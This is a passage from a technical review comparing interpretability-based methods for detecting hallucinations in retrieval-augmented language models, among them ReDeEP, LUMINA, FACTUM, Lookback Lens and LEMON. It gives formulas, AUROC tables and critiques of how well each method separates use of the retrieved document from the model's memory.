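| Llama-3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

Within a single task, ReDeEP was often not much better than guessing. Each single-task figure comes from only about 150 answers, so it could be off by several hundredths, and ReDeEP might do better with heads and layers chosen for that task. But its settings also transferred badly between datasets. With settings chosen on RAGTruth, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B on Dolly (AC) was 0.50, compared with 0.62 when Dubanowska and colleagues chose them on Dolly itself. Simple classifiers trained on a model's activations also transferred badly. One scored 0.795 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B but 0.51 on a different set of questions.

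### Measuring use of the document

*LUMINA* also objects that Sun and colleagues showed their scores are related to hallucination, but not that the scores track how much a model uses the document or its memory. It adds that their method requires choosing heads and layers for each model and dataset.

The context score in *LUMINA* doesn't involve individual heads. It compares the model's next-token probabilities given the retrieved document, *P*, with its probabilities given a random document, *Q*. The question and the answer so far stay the same. The score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that takes into account how similar the tokens are. With the cosine measure of similarity that *LUMINA* uses, it simplifies to

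$$E_t = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \sum_v (P_v - Q_v)\,\hat{e}_v \right\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{e}_v$ is the embedding of token *v*, scaled to length one. To use invented numbers, suppose that the real document gives the correct weight of the lunar samples a probability of 0.9 and the remembered weight 0.1, while a random document gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the two embeddings are at right angles, the score is 0.49. If they have a cosine similarity of 0.8, it is only about 0.10. The score may therefore understate the document's influence when the choice is between similar tokens, such as two numbers.

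This is a more direct test than ReDeEP's, because it changes the document and measures the effect. But the model sees the same partial answer with the random document, so after the first half of a name, it may predict the second half with either document. The score then falls even if the whole name came from the source. The score can also be high for a misreading, because the error still came from the passage, as with the wrong range in the ultrasound example.

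*FACTUM* objects that ReDeEP's context score covers the whole prompt, and so mixes attention to the source with attention to the instructions, the question and the first token. Sun and colleagues define the score over the retrieved text only, so the objection applies only to implementations that treat the whole prompt as context. *FACTUM*'s replacement score averages the final-layer vectors of all the source tokens, weighted by a head's attention, and compares the average with the vector of the token that the model is writing. Like the original, it relies on final-layer vectors, so it doesn't isolate what the heads contributed.

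*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) bases both scores on semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. Linear probes estimate this entropy from a single hidden state. The context score is how many standard deviations the current token's estimated entropy is above the average for the source tokens a head attends to most. The detector subtracts this score, so higher entropy relative to those source tokens makes a token look less like a hallucination, which is odd because high semantic entropy is usually a sign of hallucination.

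### Measuring what the model adds

To measure the use of memory, *LUMINA* looks at how late the model settles on its next token. Let *y* be the most likely token after the last layer *L*. For each earlier layer *l*, the logit lens gives *y* a probability $p_l(y)$, and $H_l$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of that layer's whole prediction. The score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\left(1 - \min\left(\frac{p_l(y)}{p_L(y)},\, 1\right)\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l / H_l}$$

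If *y* has a final probability of 0.8 but a probability of only 0.2 after some layer, that layer adds 0.75 times its layer number to the numerator. The score is therefore high when the prediction settles late, and higher still when the intermediate layers' predictions are uncertain.

Unlike ReDeEP, which at least isolates the feed-forward layers, this measure covers whole layers, including their attention heads. A late head that copies the answer from the document therefore raises the score for internal knowledge.

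*FACTUM* avoids the logit lens, which it describes as an unreliable guide to what a middle layer represents. It measures the length of the vector that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, and calls this parametric force. Another score, pathway alignment, is the cosine similarity between that vector and what the attention heads in the same layer add, and is negative when the two oppose each other. Wang uses the change in estimated semantic entropy across a feed-forward layer. Like ReDeEP's score, these measures can show that a layer added something, but not whether it came from memory.

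### Do the new scores pass their own tests?

*LUMINA* derives four predictions that should hold if its scores measure what they are supposed to, and tests them on RAGTruth with four models. All four predictions held in every model.

| Prediction | Range of t-statistics |
|---|---|
| Context score is higher with a document than without | 73.5 to 94.2 |
| Context score is higher for summaries than for questions | 6.2 to 27.7 |
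| Internal score is higher without a document than with one | 91.0 to 109.3 |
| Internal score is higher for business descriptions than for summaries | 7.7 to 15.9 |

The tests cover more than 65,000 tokens, so even a small difference gives a large t-statistic. If the tokens were split into two equal groups, a t-statistic of 6.2 would correspond to a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, and one of 80 to about 0.6. Tokens from the same answer are also not independent, so the differences look more certain than they are.

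Adding or removing a document clearly affects the scores, which is better validation than ReDeEP had. But a detector has the harder task of telling apart two answers that were both generated with a document, when one used it more than the other.

The comparisons between tasks are weaker evidence, because they assume that a business description needs more internal knowledge than a summary. The detection results are also harder to interpret, because business descriptions have the most hallucinations and summaries the fewest. Scores that differ between tasks in the predicted directions will therefore help to detect hallucinations in the pooled data even if they can't do so within a task. The error analysis in *LUMINA* also suggests that differences between tasks affect detection. GPT-5 attributed 64% of a sample of missed hallucinations to the generally low scores of summaries, and the paper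 recommends evaluating each task separately.

Wang tested the scores by intervening on the model. Adding noise to the attention weights made the hallucination scores fluctuate, and zeroing eight randomly chosen feed-forward layers lowered them. The drop follows partly from how the scores are calculated. A zeroed layer leaves the residual stream unchanged, so any score based on the difference before and after that layer is zero there, whatever the layer normally contributes.

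### Do better measures give better detectors?

The next table compares AUROC for *LUMINA*, ReDeEP and a much simpler signal, the model's average uncertainty about each next token. HalluRAG is a set of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset and model | Token uncertainty | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.696 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
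| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B | 0.910 | 0.677 | 0.915 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-13B | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.917 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.919 | 0.787 | 0.990 |

On RAGTruth the improvement over ReDeEP is modest, and ReDeEP is slightly ahead for Llama-3-8B. The gains on HalluRAG are large, and differences between tasks cannot explain them because HalluRAG has only one task. However, judging from the published precision and recall, each model had only about 79 test answers, of which 10 to 20 contained hallucinations. For Llama-2-7B, token uncertainty did almost as well, although it does not separate the document from memory.

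*LUMINA* is easier to apply because it gives both scores equal weight and selects no heads or layers. Wang's method still needs different settings for each model and dataset, from one to ten heads and two to 15 feed-forward layers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.0005 below ReDeEP's to 0.025 above it across three models and two datasets, so semantic entropy made little difference to detection.

### Do correct citations depend less on feed-forward layers?

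In *FACTUM*, two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, citing one source per sentence, and a larger model judged whether the cited document supported each claim. Llama-3.1-8B produced 465 correct and 107 false citations. At the digit that identified the source, both models had higher parametric force, a measure of activity in the feed-forward layers, for correct citations than for false ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hallucinations came from too much parametric knowledge.

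*FACTUM* suggests that the model uses its memory to confirm what the document states. That is possible, but the correct digit depends on the order of the documents in the prompt, which the model cannot have learned in training. At least part of the feed-forward activity may therefore be further processing of what the attention heads brought from the documents. In either case, high feed-forward activity is not in itself a sign of error.

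Correct citations also came with more attention to the first token of the input, but Wu and colleagues had found that their retrieval heads attended to this token when a model made up an answer. *FACTUM* argues that models use the token to help combine information, so attention to it may mean different things in different tasks.

The evidence that strategy changes with model size is weak. In the 3B model, pathway alignment was higher for correct citations. *FACTUM* concludes that attention and feed-forward layers in the 8B model instead contribute distinct information, because alignment was lower for correct citations. But alignment was lower only in the features chosen for one of three classifiers. With the other two, it was higher, as in the 3B model.

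For the 8B model, a logistic regression detector using all four *FACTUM* scores had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.536 using ReDeEP's scores. The gap was smaller with another classifier, at 0.736 and 0.613. Logistic regression on only the two scores that replace ReDeEP's reached 0.677, about the same as token uncertainty, which reached 0.671 without training. Most of the advantage over token uncertainty therefore came from adding the other two scores, attention to the first token and pathway alignment.

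### Scoring text that another model wrote

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied ReDeEP's scores to questions about companies' financial reports. They trained a classifier on the scores of all 448 heads and 28 feed-forward layers of Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, instead of choosing a few heads and layers by hand. The late feed-forward layers again had higher scores for hallucinated text. But context scores did not correlate with how strongly a head copies, although they had in Llama-2-7B, so the link with copying heads may not hold in every model.

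They then used Qwen's internal signals to check answers by GPT-4.1 mini. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.4%, compared with 74.7% on Qwen's own answers. The published rates imply that the detector flagged about 124 of GPT-4.1 mini's answers, including 78 of the 83 with hallucinations and about 46 false alarms. Other models, not people, provided the reference labels.

*LUMINA* can also score one model's answers using another model's internal states. Llama-2-7B detected hallucinations in Llama-3-8B's answers at least as well as Llama-3-8B did itself. This is useful when a company does not publish its model's weights, but it makes the scores harder to interpret as measures of what caused a hallucination. Qwen's attention heads and feed-forward layers had no part in writing GPT-4.1 mini's answers, so they cannot show what GPT-4.1 mini read or remembered. Tan and colleagues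 assume that any model's signals can show whether a text relies on its source. The scores are then closer to a measure of how well a text fits the document, based on a second model's internal states, and can be accurate without revealing why the model that wrote the text went wrong.

### Heads that favour memory

All these methods except *LUMINA* treat attention heads as the part that reads and feed-forward layers as the part that remembers. Research on how models recall facts had complicated this division before ReDeEP. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested models on 62,992 prompts that stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. Pythia-1.4b, an early open model, gave the false capital from the prompt 26% of the time and the true one from memory 43% of the time. It was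 more likely to give the true capital for countries that appeared often in its training data.

Yu and colleagues measured how much each head directly favoured the true or the false capital, and found heads of both kinds. When they multiplied the value vectors of one memory head by −0.7, the model gave the false capital from the prompt 86.2% of the time and the true one 4%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution as well as shrinking it, so this intervention is stronger than removing the head. Strengthening the same head raised the share of true answers only from 43% to 50%.

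The memory head was specialised rather than a general switch between memory and context. Its weights mostly promoted geographical words, and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, a set of facts from many fields, where it made both kinds of answer less common.

A head that favours a remembered answer may not store it. An earlier feed-forward layer could have added "Warsaw" to the residual stream at the word "Poland", and the head would then only move it. But *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head whose OV matrix partly converts a country into its capital, so some of the knowledge is in the head's own weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds some heads that extract facts about the subject of a prompt, and others that respond to the relation, such as which sport a person plays, and promote many possible answers.

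### Separating heads by where the answer comes from

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for the same division in newer models and across more kinds of question. Their attribution method, AttnLRP, uses one backward pass to divide the answer's logit among the components that produced it, including those that acted indirectly through later layers. They sum only the positive contributions for each head.

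They compare two conditions. In the open-book condition, the model answers from an altered passage and gives the altered answer. In the closed-book condition, it has no passage and gives the true answer from memory. If $R_h$ is a head's total contribution, its score is

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\left[R_h(\text{altered answer})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\left[R_h(\text{true answer})\right]$$

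Kahardipraja and colleagues call the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest parametric heads. Any ranking has a top and a bottom, so the labels need independent support, part of which comes from ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's answer, by 14% to 64% depending on the test. Ablating 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Ablating random heads had almost no effect. The heads were chosen using NQ-Swap, but ablating them also lowered recall on TriviaQA.

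Ablating parametric heads hardly affected answers from a passage, and slightly improved them when the passage was altered, but ablating in-context heads also hurt answers from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the in-context heads into two groups. Task heads, mostly in the middle layers, process the question, so a model needs them with or without a document. Retrieval heads, mostly in later layers, fetch the answer from the passage. A detector that treats changes to the prediction in later layers as memory, as *LUMINA* does, may therefore count some of this retrieval as remembering.

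To test what information the heads carry, Kahardipraja and colleagues saved the outputs of task and parametric heads on one prompt and inserted them into another. In one example, they inserted the parametric heads' outputs from "Albert Einstein was born on" while the model answered a question about Mike Tyson's occupation, and it answered "physicist". They also increased the retrieval heads' attention to the title of a poem hidden in a biography, to see whether the model would copy it. The table shows recall in percent.

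| Intervention | Random heads, Llama-3.1-8B | Selected heads, Llama-3.1-8B | Average gain, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a question using task heads | 18.0 | 94.8 | 78.8 |
| Insert a person's details using parametric heads | 6.7 | 38.8 | 30.4 |
| Copy a title using retrieval heads | 15.9 | 93.5 | 83.2 |

The results for task and retrieval heads are strong. Parametric heads transferred the right detail much less often, perhaps because some of the knowledge reaches the answer by other routes. The experiment shows that the outputs of parametric heads contain facts about a person, but not where the model stores those facts. Kahardipraja and colleagues did not study how the heads interact with feed-forward layers.

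ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score covers only feed-forward layers, so it misses what parametric heads add directly to the answer. ReDeEP's two scores may still be useful for detection, but they don't cleanly separate what comes from the context from what comes from the model's parameters.

Kahardipraja and colleagues also tried to identify the source of an answer directly. They used the logit lens to measure how strongly each retrieval head favoured the first answer token, then trained a linear classifier to predict whether the token came from the passage or from memory. Its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98 in three models. The heads' attention pointed to the right word in the passage 84% to 97% of the time.

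This is close to the validation that *LUMINA* found missing from earlier work, because the labels record where an answer came from, not whether it was a hallucination. The labeling works on NQ-Swap because the altered passage and the model's memory support different answers. When they agree, as they often do in ordinary use, the answer alone doesn't show which one it came from. The classifier would also correctly label the ultrasound answer as coming from the passage, even though that answer is unfaithful.

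## Can attention to the source detect unfaithful text and steer decoding?

Chuang and colleagues' Lookback Lens detects hallucinated text using only attention weights. For each head, it measures how attention divides between the prompt and the answer so far, and a classifier learns which patterns accompany hallucinations. It does not try to distinguish whether the model is reading from the prompt or recalling what it learned in training. The classifier can also choose between possible continuations while the model writes.

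### The lookback ratio

Suppose that the prompt has *N* tokens and the model is about to write token *t* of its answer. A head gives each earlier position *i* an attention weight $\alpha_i$. The lookback ratio compares the average weight of a prompt token with the average weight of a token the model has already written:

$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j, \qquad LR = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

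Because both terms are averages per token, the ratio is not the share of attention that goes to the prompt. To use invented numbers, take a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 20 tokens so far, and a head that gives 60% of its attention to the prompt and 40% to the answer. The averages are 0.0006 and 0.02, so the ratio is

$$\frac{0.0006}{0.0006 + 0.02} \approx 0.03$$

Most of the head's attention goes to the prompt, but the average answer token gets 33 times as much as the average prompt token. The ratio reaches 0.5 only when the two averages are equal, which here would require 98% of the head's attention to go to the prompt.

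The ratio also changes as the answer grows. If the same head still splits its attention 60–40 when the answer has 200 tokens, the ratio rises to 0.23.

The ratio counts all prompt tokens equally, including the first, which is often an attention sink. A head that puts 95% of its attention on the first token and 5% on a 20-token answer has a ratio of 0.28, about nine times that of the first head, although it reads almost nothing from the document. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that sinks in the prompt reflect collapsed attention rather than reliable use of the source, and aren't consistently associated with a lower risk of hallucination. Sinks among the answer's tokens are more closely associated with hallucination.

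The ratio also doesn't reflect which part of the document a head attends to. In the ultrasound example, it would be the same whether a head attended to "20 and 32" or to "24 and 30". ReDeEP's context score has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't measure how much attention the document gets.

### From ratios to a detector

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so every token of an answer comes with 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a span of text to get a vector $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$, and apply logistic regression:

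$$P(\text{faithful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\bar{\mathbf{v}} + b)}}$$

Training sets the constant *b* and one weight in $\mathbf{w}$ for each head. A higher ratio for a head raises the classifier's confidence that the text is faithful if the head's weight is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative.

For training data, Llama-2-7B-Chat summarised 1,000 news articles from CNN/DM and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, with the answer in the middle one. GPT-4o labelled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers as correct, and marked the unsupported words in the rest.

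Chuang and colleagues generated their own data because an existing collection paired human-approved answers with false ones that GPT-3.5 had written on request. A classifier trained on that collection might learn to detect who wrote an answer instead of whether it was false. They also argue that attention weights are more informative when the model wrote the text itself.

People agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers. They saw its verdict first, which may have influenced them, and they judged only the verdict on the whole text, not the words GPT-4o had marked. RAGTruth's annotators agreed much less often about marked spans than about whole answers, so the span labels are probably noisier than these figures suggest.

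### How well does it detect hallucinations?

Chuang and colleagues tested the detector in two ways. In the easier test, the spans are given in advance, and each is either entirely hallucinated or entirely faithful. In the harder test, the detector scores every window of eight tokens, and a window counts as hallucinated if any part of it overlaps a span marked as hallucinated.

They compared Lookback Lens with two other kinds of detector. One applies logistic regression to the model's hidden states, the residual stream after a chosen layer. The other is an entailment model, a separate text classifier that judges whether a document supports a statement. They trained one entailment model on their own data and also tested an existing one trained on about 731,000 examples. The table gives AUROC, with hidden states taken from layer 28.

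| Detector | Trained on → tested on | Spans, same task | Spans, new task | Windows, same task | Windows, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Questions → summaries | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback ratios | Summaries → questions | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states | Questions → summaries | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states | Summaries → questions | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |
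| Entailment, own data | Questions → summaries | – | 0.551 | – | 0.530 |
| Entailment, own data | Summaries → questions | – | 0.710 | – | 0.649 |
| Entailment, 731,000 examples | Tested on summaries | – | 0.766 | – | 0.571 |
| Entailment, 731,000 examples | Tested on questions | – | 0.586 | – | 0.618 |

With known spans, lookback ratios and hidden states perform about equally well on a new task, even though the ratios give the classifier only 1,024 numbers, compared with 4,096 from a single layer's hidden state. With windows, the ratios transfer better. Hidden states reached only 0.588 and 0.592, even when four layers were combined.

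The detector is much weaker on windows than on spans marked in advance, and windows are the realistic case because nobody marks spans while a model is writing. For a classifier trained on questions and tested on summaries, AUROC falls from 0.853 on marked spans to 0.661 on windows, so it ranks a faithful window above a hallucinated one about two times in three.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a window can contain one unsupported word and seven supported ones. Some of it may come from how Chuang and colleagues defined the known spans. An answer with no errors counted as a single faithful span of up to 256 tokens, while a hallucinated span might be a short phrase. Averages over long spans vary less, and spans that start at the beginning of an answer include the steps where the ratio depends most on length. A classifier could therefore separate some spans by their length and position.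 Windows all have the same length, so a classifier can't use length to tell them apart.

Scores on the same task are less trustworthy than scores on a new task. On the data used for training, the hidden-state classifier scored between 0.97 and 1.00, and Lookback Lens scored about 0.98 with spans and 0.87 with windows. Chuang and colleagues conclude that hidden states encourage overfitting. But the hidden-state classifier also scored higher on held-out windows (0.973) than on held-out spans (0.914), although windows are the harder test, possibly because neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens. If windows from the same answer were in both the training and test halves, a classifier could do well by memorising the answer.

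### Which heads carry the signal?

To find out how many heads matter, Chuang and colleagues trained detectors on only the heads with the largest weights in the original classifier. They report AUROC on the new task using known spans.

| Heads used | Questions → summaries | Summaries → questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| 10 with the largest weights, of either sign | 0.712 | 0.792 |
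| 100 with the largest weights, of either sign | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| 100 with the most positive weights | 0.754 | 0.744 |
| 100 with the most negative weights | 0.744 | 0.730 |

Using 100 heads, about a tenth of the model's total, works almost as well as using all of them, but using only 10 does not. The signal is also spread over many layers. Heads from layers 13 to 16 alone reach 0.812 and 0.782, while those from the first four layers reach 0.696 and 0.640. Needle tests differ in that masking 10 or 20 heads can cause most of the drop in performance. The heads whose attention predicts an error are not necessarily the ones that retrieve the answer, and Chuang and colleagues did not check how far the two groups overlap.

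*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) instead selects heads by comparing the distribution of each head's ratios across positive and negative training examples. Keeping only the most informative heads preserved the detector's performance, so many of the others are redundant.

The negative weights are more surprising, because they mean the classifier treats text as more likely to be faithful when those heads attend less to the prompt and more to the answer so far. Chuang and colleagues suggest that heads with positive weights ground the answer in the source, while those with negative weights keep it internally consistent. That is plausible, since a model can attach a correct figure to the wrong person if it doesn't take into account what it has already written in the sentence.

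In one example, the model added the unsupported words "and in Germany in the 14th century" to its answer. While it wrote them, the heads with the most positive weights had lower ratios, and those with the most negative weights had slightly higher ones.

A negative weight is still weak evidence about a single head. Suppose two heads' ratios nearly always rise and fall together, and both tend to be higher for faithful text. The classifier might weight one at +3 and the other at −2 because the small difference between them is informative. The second head would then have a negative weight even though it tends to attend more to the source when the text is faithful. The detectors that use only negative heads don't settle this either, because Chuang and colleagues trained them from scratch, so the signs of the weights could change.

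Even so, the results suggest that more attention to the source isn't always better. If it were, heads with positive weights should be enough, but 100 of them do worse than 100 chosen regardless of sign. There is similar evidence from models that describe images. *HaloProbe* (2026) finds that the last ten layers sometimes attend more to the image when the model names an object that isn't there than when it names one that is. In the first ten layers, attention to the image decreases as the description gets longer, but is about the same for real and invented objects.

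### Choosing between continuations

A model computes its attention before it generates the next token, so the lookback ratios at that step are the same for every candidate token. The detector can therefore compare only longer continuations, because attention differs at the steps after their tokens first differ.

Chuang and colleagues use this classifier to guide decoding. The model samples eight possible continuations of eight tokens each. The classifier uses each continuation's average lookback ratios to score how likely it is to be faithful, and the model keeps the one with the highest score. The model then repeats the process from there until the answer is complete.

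The classifier was trained only on the CNN/DM summaries. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. GPT-4o judged 1,000 XSum summaries, and a Natural Questions output counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table shows the percentage correct for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Method for choosing a continuation | XSum | Natural Questions |
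|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Lookback ratios | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Hidden states, three different layers | 47.5 to 48.9 | 73.0 to 73.9 |
| Entailment model, own data | 44.1 | 72.5 |
| Entailment model, 731,000 examples | 59.0 | 74.2 |

On XSum, the number of incorrect summaries fell from 510 to 414. This 9.6-point gain in accuracy is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although Chuang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Sampling alone can't explain the gain either, because choosing among samples by their hidden states left accuracy slightly below the greedy baseline. The lookback-ratio classifier did about as well as an entailment model trained on about 700 times as much data.

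The gain on Natural Questions is harder to attribute to attention. Every method improved the score, including those that failed on XSum, and the best hidden-state classifier came within a point of Lookback Lens (75.0 against 75.4 with four-token continuations). Part of the improvement may come from sampling. A run that picked one of the eight continuations at random would have tested this.

In the summary experiment, GPT-4o both labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final summaries. The classifier may therefore have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes and benefited when GPT-4o repeated them as judge. GPT-4o's high agreement with people limits how much this could matter.

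In a conversation test, the average rating GPT-4o gave answers for faithfulness to the chat history rose from 6.08 to 6.27 out of 10, while the average rating GPT-4 gave for general quality stayed at 5.10. The 0.19 gain is small and the test had only 50 questions, but there was no sign that the method made the answers worse.

In the example with the invented figure of $100m, the article reports that Beyoncé topped a list of the highest-paid female musicians, ahead of Taylor Swift, who earned $64m, but gives no total for Beyoncé. A continuation that included the $100m scored 0.05, and one with $80m scored 0.12. The model kept a continuation that scored 0.94, which mentioned endorsement deals and a surprise album.

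The detector scored another error less decisively. An opening with $30m, which can't be right for someone ranked above a person who earned $64m, scored 0.65 and was rejected only because there were better candidates. The final summary is also slightly muddled, because it can be read as attributing her concert income of $2.4m per city to the endorsement deals and the album, whereas the article uses them to explain why she topped the list.

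Guided decoding can only pick from the continuations the model samples, so it fails if all eight are wrong. It is also slow. On Chuang and colleagues' hardware, an answer took 20 to 30 seconds with the 7B model and 40 to 60 seconds with the 13B model.

### Transfer to a larger model

Llama-2-13B has 1,600 heads, and none has an obvious counterpart in the 7B model. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same answers, then used linear regression to predict the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. They could then apply the 7B classifier to the 13B model without retraining it, and fitting the regression required no hallucination labels.

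With known spans, the transferred classifier's AUROC on a new task was 0.735 for summaries and 0.782 for questions, lower than the 0.840 and 0.843 of a classifier trained on the 13B model. With windows, the gap was smaller, but both classifiers were weak, with AUROCs from 0.588 to 0.608.

Chuang (2026), in *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, gives the results for guided decoding with the 13B model.

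| Classifier used with Llama-2-13B | XSum | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 52.9 | 74.0 |
| Trained on 13B, same type of task | 57.9 | 75.6 |
| Trained on 7B, same type of task | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Trained on 13B summaries | – | 74.8 |
| Trained on 7B summaries | – | 73.7 |

The 7B classifier raised accuracy on XSum by 3.2 points. With 1,000 summaries, that is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. On question answering, the 7B classifier did better than the one trained on the 13B model, which suggests that differences of a point or so are mostly noise. Changing both the model and the task removed the benefit.

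### Does low attention cause the errors?

Guided decoding does not change how any head attends. The model generates eight continuations as usual, and the classifier keeps one. If the continuations it keeps are more often faithful, that shows only that the ratios contain information about faithfulness. The large entailment model improved results on XSum by about as much using only the text, and that improvement doesn't show that its scores cause the language model to be faithful.

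Low ratios and invented text could have a common cause. If the document doesn't contain the information needed to continue a sentence, the heads may attend to it less and the model may guess. In that case, forcing the heads to attend to the document would not supply the missing information.

Part of the detector's signal could also be a result of the error rather than a cause of it. At each step the model attends before it chooses a token, so attention can affect that choice. But the detector averages over eight tokens. If the second token begins an invented name, the model has to attend to its own text to complete the name, which lowers the ratio for the rest of the window.

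Testing whether attention causes faithfulness requires changing it, as *COMPASS* (2025) does by adjusting heads while the model writes.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over what attention weights reveal began well before this detector. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of how much each input word mattered. They also found very different attention patterns that gave equivalent predictions. They concluded that attention does not show why a model made a prediction.

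Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just the attention weights. They trained models that reached similar predictions with deliberately different attention patterns, but these patterns performed poorly when used as fixed weights in another model. The original patterns therefore contained something useful that the alternatives lacked.

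*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes using saliency methods instead of attention when a developer wants to know which input words mattered most, because saliency methods exist for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expects the dispute to continue for some time, and notes that altering attention weights without retraining the model can bias the tests.

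Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks, an older design, so their results may not carry over directly to a transformer with a thousand heads. Lookback Lens also relies on a weaker assumption than the one under debate. For detection, its ratios only have to differ between faithful and unfaithful text, even if they don't explain any particular answer. The objections apply when someone treats a low ratio as the reason for an error, especially since attention weights leave out what a head writes, which Logit-Contribution Scoring is meant to measure.

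### Newer detectors based on attention

Lookback ratios are still in use, partly because they have become easier to compute. Attention-based detectors need the full table of attention weights, but modern software usually calculates attention in small blocks and never stores that table. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) uses that block-by-block calculation to compute the averages that five published detectors need, including Lookback Lens. Adding attention features significantly improved F1 in six of the 12 combinations of dataset and proxy model, and never significantly lowered it.

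A bigger problem is that a lookback classifier learns a weight for each numbered head, and the same number doesn't identify an equivalent head in another model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a RAGTruth task about a restaurant that closes on Mondays. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that it opens from Monday to Sunday. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so their lookback ratios can be compared head by head. At the word "Sunday", the correlation was 0.04. Over 104 hallucinated words that the models shared, it averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

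LEMON is a neural network designed to give the same output regardless of how the heads within a layer are ordered. It treats the answer as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as links, and passes information along the links. Its most accurate version applies the same calculation to every head and averages the results at the end. LEMON also uses the probability the language model gave each token it wrote.

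To keep the graph small, LEMON drops links with low attention and merges all the prompt tokens into one node. Like the lookback ratio, it therefore records how strongly the model attends to the prompt but not which words in the prompt it attends to.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. They trained on all three RAGTruth tasks together but calculated AUROC within each task, so a detector could not raise its score just by recognising that a text was a business description.

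| Detector | Mean AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios, with heads matched between models | 0.571 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.598 |
| LEMON's method with token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON's method with attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Without matching heads, the lookback classifier performed close to chance, as expected from the low correlations. The matching procedure helped a little, but it pairs heads only by their average ratios on a single answer. Chuang and colleagues had a better basis for their mapping because their two models came from the same family and processed the same texts.

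A version of the network trained only on the model's probability for each token reached 0.645, so attention adds about 0.05 to the score. The full detector did much better on questions, with a mean of 0.76, than on summaries or business descriptions, with a mean of 0.66 for each.

Labelling errors may have lowered some of these scores. RAGTruth has human labels for only three of the six models, so Qwen2.5-32B labelled the other three models' answers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked 90 of these answers and found that Qwen had often marked supported statements as unsupported. For example, it flagged a statement that a pizza restaurant is in Santa Barbara, although the record gives that city. Average scores were 0.65 to 0.66 for the three models with automatic labels and 0.69 to 0.76 for the three with human labels.

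LEMON's advantage mostly disappears when labels are available for the new model. When both methods had the same ten labelled examples, LEMON scored 0.022 higher than a lookback classifier, and with more examples the two performed about equally well. Simple lookback ratios are therefore still a reasonable choice for anyone who can label some of a model's answers.

Because LEMON scores text as the model writes it, it can also stop an answer when an error becomes likely, though this does not produce a better answer. When it cut Llama-2-13B's answers to questions so that users received 90% of the text on average, the share of hallucinated text fell by more than 43%, and 73% of the answers remained complete. This was one of the easiest cases for the detector, with an AUROC of 0.851. Monitoring this model slowed generation by 6% to 8%, far less than sampling eight continuations at every step.

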